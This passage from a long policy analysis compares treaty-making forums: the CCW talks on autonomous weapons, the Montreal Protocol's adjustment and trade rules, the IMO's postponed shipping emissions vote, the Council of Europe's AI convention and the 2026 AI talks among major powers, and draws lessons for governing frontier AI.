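The case for calling it an advance rests partly on the wording of successive mandates. The parties agreed to consider "possible measures" in 2021, to formulate elements of an instrument in 2023, and to elaborate the instrument in 2026. They also have a definition. The American delegate said the group had long struggled to agree on one, partly because the technology was changing so fast, and he counted it among the main achievements of the September report. All the states that would have to change their behaviour took part in writing it. India gave this as a reason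 for staying in Geneva, where major military powers sit alongside a wider membership.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically. She stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. Austria had warned in September that another mandate to deliberate would not settle the issues left over from the group's last week. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and said that the risks had grown during 2026. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

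The record since 2021 gives more support to the critics. Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries in favour of new law that year, and Stop Killer Robots counted 130 in 2026, some of them outside the convention. The added support changed the wording of the mandate but did not produce a commitment to binding rules, because the main objectors did not change their positions. In September Russia's delegate said that he saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should decide for itself how to exercise human control.

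Those objectors can still block a treaty by refusing the text of the instrument, the recommendation on its legal form, or a later decision by the parties to adopt a protocol. Even if a protocol were adopted, they could decline to ratify it. One likely reason they resist so hard is that a treaty affects opinion about a weapon even in countries that never join. India's delegate warned against stigmatising new technologies and against parallel sets of rules.

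Keeping the military powers in the talks therefore has some value, since a definition that Russia and the United States accept would be useful in any later agreement. It is less useful for reaching a binding decision, because these powers stay largely on the understanding that they can block one.

### Moving to another forum

In den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the Geneva talks failed. Campaign groups have long recommended this. In 2021, Human Rights Watch pointed to the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, which states negotiated outside the CCW.

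Supporters could also use a less drastic route inside the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. The 66 parties that had said they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft would be just enough if all of them were willing to override the objectors. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route.

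However, Article 8 also requires such a conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, and states adopted the convention by consensus. Opponents could therefore argue that they can still veto the protocol, even though a majority can start the negotiations.

Supporters of a landmine ban avoided that problem by negotiating outside the convention. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines by consensus but did not ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate a separate treaty. They completed the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States attended and asked for an exception for mines in Korea, but the others refused, and it did not sign. China, India, Pakistan and Russia also stayed out. The treaty needed ratification by any 40 states and entered into force in March 1999.

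About 160 states are still parties to the ban on antipersonnel mines, and they have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. But the ban does not apply to the powers that stayed out, and some members have begun to leave as a result. Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine antipersonnel mines in 2024, although Ukraine had joined the ban. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia.

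States also took the nuclear test ban out of a consensus forum after India blocked it there, but it is still not in force because every state on a fixed list must ratify it. With an entry-into-force clause like the landmine ban's, it would have taken effect decades ago for the states that wanted it. The countries most likely to test, including the United States, Russia, China and North Korea, would still have been free to do so.

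So negotiators who change forum must still decide whether the treaty takes effect without the main military powers or only after they join. Waiting is unattractive because armies are already using autonomous weapons. A treaty among willing states could be in force within a few years and might make these weapons less acceptable elsewhere. But European governments that gave up the landmine ban because Russia was outside it would have the same reason to stay out of this treaty.

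Compliance would also be harder to check than with landmines, which inspectors can count in storage and watch an army destroy. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look the same as one that doesn't, since the difference can lie in the software. In September, Turkey rejected any reading of the group's report that would require sharing source code or training data, which inspectors might well need to see.

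The 163 votes in New York also overstate how many governments would join talks outside the convention. In September, South Africa's delegate asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned in the same speech against moving the talks out of the convention.

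## Treaty bodies that vote: the ozone layer and ship emissions

The landmine ban took effect without the main military powers, and the nuclear test ban cannot take effect until nine more states ratify it. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided both outcomes. It started among a few dozen states that used most of the chemicals, and two decades later it covered nearly every country. Its parties can also tighten its limits by vote, without another round of ratification. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, can also make binding rules by vote. In October 2025 its members voted to postpone a decision on a plan to cut ships' emissions.

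### Starting with the main users

In 1985 governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer that covered research and monitoring but required no cuts, according to *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) by IISD, a Canadian research institute. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol set limits on five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level and then cut it in stages to half that level from July 1998.

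Article 16 set two main conditions for entry into force. At least eleven states had to ratify, and together they had to account for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986. Eleven ratifications are easy to get, so the consumption requirement mattered more. It kept the treaty from taking effect with only countries that hardly used the chemicals, without naming any state whose ratification was essential. A country could delay the treaty on its own only if it accounted for more than a third of world consumption.

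The parties met both conditions by 1 January 1989, the earliest date the treaty allowed. By then 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified, according to the table in HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's edition of the text. The United States ratified in April 1988, Japan in September and the Soviet Union in November.

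The 1987 text also required opponents of the last CFC cut, from 80% to 50% of the 1986 level, to win a vote to stop it. The cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

### The cost of staying outside

When a treaty has so few members, other states have an incentive to stay out and sell the restricted goods. To counter this, Article 4 required every party, within a year of the treaty's entry into force, to ban imports of the listed chemicals from states that had not joined. The parties also had to draw up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from the same states. They agreed to study whether to extend the ban to goods made with the chemicals but not containing them.

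Restrictions on exports came later. The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can normally deduct what it sells abroad. From 1993 parties could no longer deduct exports to non-parties, which meant that each tonne sold to a non-party used up part of the seller's own allowance. *The London Amendment (1990)*, published by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, went further and banned these exports from the same year. It also defined non-parties separately for each chemical, so a country that had joined the original treaty but refused the limits on a newly added chemical would count as a non-party for trade in that chemical.

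This pressure grows with membership, because each country that joins leaves those outside with one fewer supplier and one fewer customer. If only eleven small consumers had joined, the pressure would have been negligible, which is another reason the two-thirds condition mattered. Article 4 also let parties keep trading with a country that had not joined, provided they found that it was complying fully with the limits and had supplied data to prove this.

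Poorer countries also had positive reasons to join. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. The London Amendment then created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs that developing countries face in switching to other chemicals. Donors had pledged more than $2 billion to it by 2007, when the treaty had 191 parties. Nobody can say exactly how much of the growth in membership came from the trade bans and how much from the money. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance was associated with far more ratifications across environmental treaties, so the fund probably accounts for a good deal of the growth.

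### Tightening the limits by vote

The parties can change the limits on a chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment". Expert panels review the science, technology and costs at least every four years. Any proposed adjustment must build on those reviews and reach the parties six months before they meet. The parties must first try to reach consensus, but if they fail, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN Secretary-General's office notifies them.

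Under the 1987 text, the states in that two-thirds majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' consumption. This favoured rich countries, which used most of the chemicals at the time, but their advantage would have shrunk as they cut their use and countries with a ten-year delay made up a growing share of the total. In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with two separate majorities, one among the developing countries entitled to the delay and one among all the others. Both groups vote at the same meeting. The current rule appears in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

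Suppose that 150 developing and 40 developed countries vote. A two-thirds majority is 127 votes, so the developing countries could pass a proposal alone if this were the only test. Under the second test, they also need 21 developed countries. If all 40 developed countries want a change, they need 87 developing countries to reach 127, and 87 is already more than half of that group. So in practice the separate majorities mostly protect the smaller bloc.

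Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The 1987 text allowed a two-thirds vote to make such a decision effective, but the London Amendment deleted that provision. Ratification is much slower than a binding vote. The parties adopted the Beijing Amendment, which added controls on one more chemical, in 1999, and nearly eight years later 132 of the 191 parties had ratified it.

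### The 2007 adjustment

The best example of an adjustment concerns hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry adopted as a less harmful replacement for CFCs. By 2007, HCFC production was rising in developing countries. Under the existing schedule, developed countries had until 2030 to stop using HCFCs and developing countries until 2040.

At the parties' meeting in Montreal that September, the United States called for a faster schedule for phasing out HCFCs. It argued that this would do more for the climate than the Kyoto Protocol, since HCFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. Argentina and Brazil had jointly proposed a faster schedule too, though Brazil said the change depended on sufficient funding. China listed obstacles, including a lack of alternative technologies. A smaller contact group worked on the text into the last evening and reported agreement at 9.35 pm, and the president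 closed the meeting at 10.54, according to IISD (2007). The new schedule appears in UNEP's *Decision XIX/6*.

| | Developed countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier end date | 2030 | 2040 |
| New end date | 2020 | 2030 |
| Cuts on the way | 75% by 2010, 90% by 2015 | Freeze in 2013, then 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Allowance for servicing equipment | 0.5% until 2030 | 2.5% a year on average until 2040 |

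In the same decision, the parties promised "stable and sufficient" money from the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs. The new limits became binding on every party on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting (IISD, 2008).

All 191 parties, all but five of the countries the UN recognised, took the decision by consensus, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*. The possibility of a vote may still have affected the bargaining. Unlike at the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, China could not have blocked the change alone. A majority of the developing countries could have blocked it, and the promise of money answered their main concern.

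But the voting rule didn't settle every dispute. In 2003 the parties failed to agree on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, and called an extra meeting. In 2005 they postponed a European proposal to adjust developing countries' schedule for phasing it out.

### How silence becomes consent in shipping law

The IMO has 176 member states and oversees more than 50 treaties and agreements. Amendments used to take effect only after a share of the parties, usually two-thirds, had formally accepted them, and many governments never did. Between 1966 and 1973, members adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none received enough acceptances to take effect, according to IMO's *Conventions*.

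Their solution was tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Article 16 of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL, sets out how it works for the technical annexes:

1. A party proposes an amendment, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before considering it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt it.
3. The parties then have a set period, of at least ten months, in which to object. The amendment fails if a third of them do so, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half of the world's tonnage.
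4. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for everyone except parties that have opted out of it.

A rule on collecting ships' fuel data followed this procedure. The IMO committee adopted it in 2016 and set a deadline of 1 September 2017 for objections, and the rule took effect on 1 March 2018.

The procedure resembles a reverse vote because members who do nothing help the proposal pass, but a third of the members can stop it. Tonnage is also counted by flag, which gives weight to countries with large ship registries, such as Panama and Liberia, regardless of who owns the ships. MARPOL gives outvoted states more ways to avoid being bound than the ozone rule does.

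| | Ozone adjustment | MARPOL annex amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed if consensus fails | Two-thirds, plus majorities of both developing and developed parties | Two-thirds |
| What can stop it after adoption | Nothing in the rule | Objections from a third of parties or half of tonnage |
| What an outvoted state can do | Leave the treaty | Opt out of the amendment |

Opting out of a MARPOL amendment has limited value because a state's ships could still face the rule in other countries' ports. The state counts as a non-party for that amendment, and MARPOL requires parties to treat non-parties' ships no better than others.

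Under Article 16, when the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can also decide to require express acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, whose fleets make up at least half of world tonnage. This option, which is effectively a return to the old system, became a central issue in 2025.

### The vote to postpone

Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 IMO members agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by or around 2050. In April 2025 they approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which combined a global fuel standard with a charge on ships whose emissions exceeded a threshold. The money would reward low-emission ships and help vulnerable countries. The draft had the support of 63 states, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025).

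The Marine Environment Protection Committee, which is responsible for the framework, held an extraordinary session from 14 to 17 October 2025 to consider adopting it. President Trump called the framework a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping" and threatened sanctions against countries that voted for it, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet* (2026). Saudi Arabia and Russia also opposed adoption. The IMO delayed the vote by a year. Schuler's *IMO Delays Vote on Global Shipping Carbon Tax by One Year* (2025) blamed the delay on procedural sabotage by the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers.

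Delegates also disagreed about the acceptance procedure. The draft resolution used tacit acceptance, but some delegations wanted express acceptance. Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, said this dispute crystallised the divide. If the delegations seeking express acceptance had succeeded, supporters of the rule could have won the vote on adoption and then waited years for enough governments to accept it.

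On the last day, a motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). Saudi Arabia had reportedly proposed it. Postponing the decision needed only a simple majority, whereas adoption needed two-thirds. If the same 106 states had voted on adoption, 71 would have had to vote yes, and 36 could have blocked it. The real thresholds would have differed somewhat, because only parties to the relevant MARPOL annex could vote on adoption.

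It is hard to tell how many votes the threats changed. The fall from 63 supporters in April to 49 opponents of delay in October may reflect American pressure, but some supporters may have preferred a delay to losing the main vote. Atchison (2025), in *IMO: net-zero framework adoption postponed*, reported that by the end of the week neither side seemed to have a winning majority.

### A year of talks and no vote

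The adjournment was meant to give members time to reach consensus. In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). A group of eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, said that any framework should rest on consensus, which would have given each of them a veto that the treaty does not provide.

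The committee left the framework unchanged at its spring session, but members could now propose revisions. After talks in September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for pricing emissions and rewarding early movers, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). If they were right, supporters could have won a vote on something close to the original plan.

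A working group met again in late November and failed to agree on a text. It did not even adopt a summary of the informal talks, because some states objected to recognising it formally. Of the states that spoke, a majority still backed the framework's basic design, according to a reading by University College London researchers in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Several delegations also argued that mandatory payments fell outside the MARPOL annex.

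The IMO had set aside 4 December to resume the adjourned session and vote, but on 30 November it gave that day to the committee's regular meeting, so there was no vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Members did agree on an outline for a new legal text. A working group will take it up from 31 March to 6 April 2027, before a one-day committee meeting on 8 April, according to *Lloyd's Register* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος about an assessment by the ship classification society. The outline mentions 2029 as a possible date for entry into force, two years later than members first planned, but they have not agreed on that date.

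Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, implementation and verification (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026). His argument has some force, since the IMO cannot enforce its own rules and relies on governments to do so. Countries that register many ships would have had to apply a rule they had voted against, and an environmentalist who followed the talks counted Panama and Liberia among the opponents (cash.ch, *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, 2026).

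Waiting also carries the risk that countries will make their 2025 agreement less ambitious to reach consensus, as World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) warned. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026) noted that the new talks have already reopened the fuel targets and parts of the pricing system. When a body that can vote chooses not to for the sake of unity, its most determined members have nearly as much power as they would under a consensus rule.

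### The United States for and against

The most useful comparison between the two cases is the position of the United States. In the 2007 ozone negotiations, it was among the governments pressing for faster cuts, and its support meant that the remaining bargaining was mostly about dates and money. The adjustment rule then made the new limits binding on 191 countries at once without requiring national ratification, which consensus alone could not have done.

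In 2025 the United States opposed the rule on ship emissions. In Geneva, governments that preferred a weak mandate on autonomous weapons could stay quiet while Russia objected, but a vote on ship emissions would have shown which states supported the rule, and Trump threatened to punish those states. Such threats work best on small countries that depend on American trade, and enough of these countries can change the result in a body where every country has one vote. Majority rule removed the large opponents' formal veto, but they could still put pressure on individual voters.

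The case leaves open whether a vote can succeed against a major power, because nobody has tested the two-thirds majority that observers saw in September 2026. Even so, a victory would have left the supporters with an opponent that could opt out, retaliate and perhaps persuade a third of the parties to object.

Supporters have some leverage outside the IMO. The EU and Britain already have their own emissions rules for shipping, and shipowners dislike following several systems at once. Before the December meeting, a coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework. Trade bans put similar pressure on countries outside the ozone treaty, but the pressure from these shipping rules falls mainly on companies, and the American government has so far not given way.

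### What made ozone easier

The Montreal Protocol succeeded partly because a small number of chemical producers made CFCs, so a treaty could begin with few members and still cover most of the market. Frontier AI is similarly concentrated. A threshold based on a share of activity, perhaps of the computing power used to train the most capable models, could bring in the most important countries without naming each one as a veto holder. But if one country had more than a third of that computing power, a two-thirds threshold would give it a veto anyway.

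Industry could also replace CFCs, at first partly with HCFCs and later with less harmful chemicals, and refrigerators worked as well with the substitutes. Ships currently have fewer options. Biofuels more than doubled their share of reported marine fuel in 2025, but only to 1.2%, and other clean fuels are scarce and expensive. Frontier AI poses a different problem, because a government that gives up a more capable model loses the capability it wanted, unless the limit applies only to dangerous uses or to unsafe ways of building the model.

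Governments can measure the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals. Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year, and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports. In 2007 many delegations complained about illegal trade, but customs officers can at least seize a cylinder of gas. Officials could count advanced chips in a similar way, and a ban on selling them to countries outside a treaty would resemble Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol. A trained model is much harder to track, because its owner can copy it in minutes or let foreign customers use it over the internet.

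The effect of any such ban would also depend on which countries had joined. The ozone trade measures put little pressure on a country that made its own chemicals and had a large home market. The United States was such a country, and it ratified the ozone treaty before it took effect.

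## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its closed drafting group

The governments that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, did much of the drafting in a group that companies and campaigners could not attend. They could not agree to control AI companies in the way that the governments in the ozone treaty had agreed to control what private manufacturers made and sold.

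The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that has 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its AI convention deals with the technology's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe can join some of the Council's treaties, including its convention on cybercrime.

In 2019 the Council set up a committee to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. Campaigners, academics and companies took part in its working groups, and a consultation in 2021 drew 260 responses. Before the drafting was closed, the committee's study had already proposed a framework convention as one option. Such a convention sets broad principles and leaves each state to decide how to carry them out. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the study's three arguments for this option: detailed rules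 might be premature, states would accept general ones more readily, and rigid ones might obstruct innovation.

A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, began negotiating in 2022. According to the Council of Europe, 57 states took part. These were the Council's 46 members, five permanent observers (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) and six other states (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). The EU and 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part. Only the 46 members could vote.

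### Who closed the drafting

The committee decided in September 2022 to give the drafting to a group of "potential Parties" to the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the committee's next plenary. This criterion admitted the United States, which had no vote, and excluded every non-state observer. It did not make the group small, because all 57 states and the EU could become parties. Up to 58 delegations were therefore eligible, far more than in the small expert groups that write technical standards. This makes the group better evidence about private negotiation than about group size.

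Six organisations, including the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to Schneider asking for seats, or at least permission to observe silently. They repeated the request at the plenary in January 2023, and four member governments supported closer observation. Schneider replied that involving outsiders in treaty-making did not mean opening every discussion to them. He invited the voting members to reconsider the decision, and they upheld it. At the same meeting they admitted four more organisations as observers to the committee.

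The official report does not identify the government that first asked for a closed group. That month the news site Euractiv, quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*, reported that the United States had asked for it "to avoid countries' positions becoming public". Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that the committee had never formally agreed to the proposal, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded it in the minutes as agreed. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* also named the United States, but it relied on Euractiv and so is not independent confirmation.

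Whatever happened in September, the voting members endorsed the closed group in January. The closed group also suited other governments. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a study based partly on interviews, reports that officials defended a states-only group as faster and more candid, because countries' positions had been leaking. Schneider also told delegates in February 2023 that negotiators must be able to take positions without being quoted in public.

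Observer organisations could no longer hear governments argue over the wording. The group's papers were confidential, so the organisations could not consult their own members about them, and the tight timetable left them little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. Some repeated their written comments aloud in plenary to make sure delegates acknowledged them.

Under Schneider's plan, a plenary would be held before and after every meeting of the drafting group, and anyone there could propose wording, including those outside the group. Within a few days of each drafting meeting, all participants would receive the new text and the reasons for the changes.

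Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that the closure conflicted with the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society, and Hoxtell agrees. Stoyanova points out that confidential drafting is normal at the Council. In 1965 its ministers rejected a proposal to publish the preparatory papers of its treaties and agreed to issue explanatory reports that would not reveal who had argued for what. When she asked for the AI convention's papers in 2025, the secretariat told her that they were not public. The closure could therefore be consistent with the Council's usual practice and still breach the committee's terms of reference.

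### Coverage of private companies

The chair and secretariat prepared the first text, the "Zero Draft" of June 2022. It applied to the design, development and use of AI by public and private bodies. It gave people specific rights, including access to relevant records, human review of decisions and notice that they were dealing with an AI system. A revised draft, published in February 2023, was largely the same. Stoyanova's comparison of the drafts shows that by the next published version, in July 2023, negotiators had removed the direct coverage of companies and nearly all of the specific rights.

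The dispute over companies continued for another eight months. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies and companies working for them, unless a state opted in to broader coverage. According to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, the talks reached a stalemate in January 2024, when the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The United States largely prevailed in March.

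Article 3 of the final text applies the whole treaty to public authorities and to private bodies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, each state "shall address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which the explanatory report says may include voluntary ones. The Commission did win a requirement that each state declare which option it has chosen.

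Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, lists three declarations on how signatories will cover companies. Norway and the EU will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, the EU through its own AI Act. Ukraine will take other appropriate measures instead. Britain and the United States have signed but have not declared which option they will take.

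### National security

The two sides reversed roles on national security, with American officials wanting the treaty to cover it, according to Hoxtell's interviewees. They reasoned that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, would then have to accept limits on how their security services use AI if they wanted to join. EU governments had not given the Commission a mandate to include national security, which they had also insisted on exempting from the AI Act. The United States gave way, and the final text does not require states to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security.

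Civil society groups opposed a blanket exemption and won a condition that exempted activities must be consistent with international law, including human rights law. National defence had already been removed from the convention's scope by June 2023, as Euractiv reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*.

### Secrecy and state interests

The final text is weaker than the Zero Draft, but the difference is a poor measure of the effect of secrecy. States had not yet bargained over the Zero Draft, and they would probably have weakened it in an open meeting too.

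Industry's experience suggests that seats in the drafting group mattered less than governments' interests. Companies were also excluded from the group, but the treaty still suited them. Their representatives said little in the plenaries because they could see early on that the treaty would not impose direct obligations on them, and their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft.

Domestic law explains much of what the main negotiators wanted. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration's executive orders applied mostly to federal agencies, so American negotiators would have struggled to promise rules for companies. The EU's position on security came from its member governments. Both positions were known even though the sessions were closed. According to the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a campaign group, more than 90 organisations and academics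 signed an open letter asking negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject a blanket security exemption. Public pressure did not change the position of either the US or the EU.

EU countries held 27 of the 46 votes, while the United States, Canada and Japan had none, so the votes do not explain the result on companies either. Many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, preferred a treaty with many members to a more ambitious one. The AI Act already bound them to stricter rules, so they lost little at home by accepting a weak treaty. The United States could therefore get its way by threatening to stay out. This fits the argument in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) that states keep the deciding role even in AI talks that include many other participants.

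Secrecy probably mattered more for details and for accountability. The specific rights disappeared between two published drafts, and outsiders still cannot establish which governments wanted them removed. If observers had been in the room, they could at least have objected before the wording was settled. They still helped secure a requirement for risk and impact assessments in Article 16 and a passage on environmental impact in the explanatory report, through the plenaries and written comments.

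### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The committee finished the text in March 2024, the Council's ministers adopted it that May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories: 15 Council members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news report *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* (Sud.ua).

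The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. The EU's 27 member countries all belong to the Council, but the EU signed on their behalf and none has signed separately. The three are likely to come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

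No single country can hold up the treaty, whereas any of nine can hold up the nuclear test ban, so the delay must have other causes. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, suggests two. Ratification can require parliamentary approval and new domestic rules, and some governments may be wary of a follow-up body that could gradually narrow their freedom to regulate. Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it is a binding treaty in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting AI rules as soon as they sign. The gap between signing and ratifying also fits Elsig and Milewicz's finding that taking part in talks encourages signing but not ratification.

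The Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will follow up on the treaty once it enters into force. It will review how states carry out the treaty, discuss its interpretation and consider amendments, and it can hold public hearings. It is not a court and cannot impose penalties. The treaty leaves the Conference's rules of procedure to the parties, so the first few states to ratify will have a large say in how much governments must disclose and what role outsiders get. Observers could regain some influence through the Conference.

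### What a state must do about frontier models

The convention has no special category for frontier AI. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include the most capable models, but a government's obligations depend on who is using the model and for what.

| Activity | What the treaty requires of a state that has joined |
|---|---|
| A ministry, or a contractor acting for it, uses a model in decisions about people | Apply the treaty in full, including risk assessments, records, notice and ways to complain |
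| A company sells access to a model | Address the risks, either through the treaty's rules or by other measures |
| A developer researches and builds a model | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| An intelligence agency uses a model for national security | Nothing under the treaty's main rules, but the activity must respect international law |
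| A defence ministry uses a model for national defence | Nothing |

The research exemption is the largest gap for frontier AI, because a developer can train a dangerous model and use it internally before selling it to anyone. The treaty also requires governments to be able to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but does not list any they must ban. It sets no limit on computing power or capability and does not provide for international inspectors. In the EU, the AI Act already regulates developers, so ratification adds little for them.

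### A binding text with few firm duties

Defenders of the closed drafting group can point to the speed of the negotiations. The Commission delayed serious bargaining until 2023 while it waited for a mandate, but the committee still produced a binding text less than two years after its first plenary in April 2022. By then, talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for a decade without a treaty. Irish Tech News reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council's Secretary General, credited an "open and inclusive approach" to drafting, a description the excluded observers would dispute.

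Hoxtell adds that general principles can outlast particular technologies, as the Council's cybercrime convention has. Stoyanova argues that the lack of fixed risk categories does not weaken the obligations, and she expects the principles to help develop human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights often draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. The AI convention could therefore influence rulings against governments that have not ratified it, though no case has yet shown this.

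Critics object mainly to the treatment of companies. Karine Caunes of CAIDP argued that most risks to human rights and democracy come from how companies design and use AI. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Hoxtell notes another gap, the absence of China, India and Russia from the talks.

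The critics have the better case so far. Negotiators weakened the rules on companies largely to bring in the United States, and one of Hoxtell's interviewees thought it highly unlikely that the Trump administration would ratify the convention. The weaker text could still prove worthwhile if Britain, Canada and Japan, which supported the American position, ratify the convention, but none had done so by October 2026. If a later American government ratified it, that government would have to declare how it intends to address the risks from private companies.

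## Two, seven and 193 states: the AI talks of 2026

The Council of Europe's negotiators weakened their rules on companies to bring in the United States. In 2026 American officials discussed AI with China alone, with the other members of the G7, and with all members of the United Nations. The United States and China also each gathered a group of partner countries. None of these talks produced a binding limit on frontier models.

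| Talks | Participants | Main result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| G7 summit, Évian, June | 7 states, with 5 partner countries and company executives as guests | A declaration on children's safety online |
| Pax Silica summit, Washington, June | 24 signatories, led by the United States | A joint statement in favour of AI growth |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva, July | 193 states, with companies, campaigners and academics | Discussion of a scientific report |
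| World AI Cooperation Organization, Shanghai, July | 29 states, led by China | An agreement to set up the organisation |
| US–China summits, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November | 2 states | A dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and an oral understanding on military decisions |

### Washington and Shenzhen

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, starting in Beijing in May. Shortly before their September meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. In *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) had described the planned talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

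In public, Trump took a different line that week, telling the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that on the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

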